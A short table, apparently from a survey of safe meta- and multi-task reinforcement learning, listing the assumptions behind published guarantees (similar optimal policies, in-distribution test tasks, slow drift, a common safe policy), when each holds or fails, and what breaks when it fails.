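| Similar optimal policies | Khattar and colleagues; for cautious policies, Xu and Zhu | Same goal, varied dynamics | Different goals, or near-ties in reward | Little or no gain over learning each task separately; for Xu and Zhu, a larger excess cost or a more cautious comparison |
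| Test task from the training distribution | Ni and Kamgarpour; Xu and Zhu | Tests in the same simulator | A real robot after training in simulation | The guarantee no longer applies, and the real cost can exceed the limit |
| Slow drift | Khattar and colleagues, for the dynamic bound | Gradual wear | Sudden changes in weather or rules | The average bound stops shrinking as tasks accumulate |
| Common safe policy | Xu and Zhu; with a margin, Ni and Kamgarpour | Dangers that the robot can sense | Hidden dangers in different places | Training has no solution, or a small margin makes testing very long |
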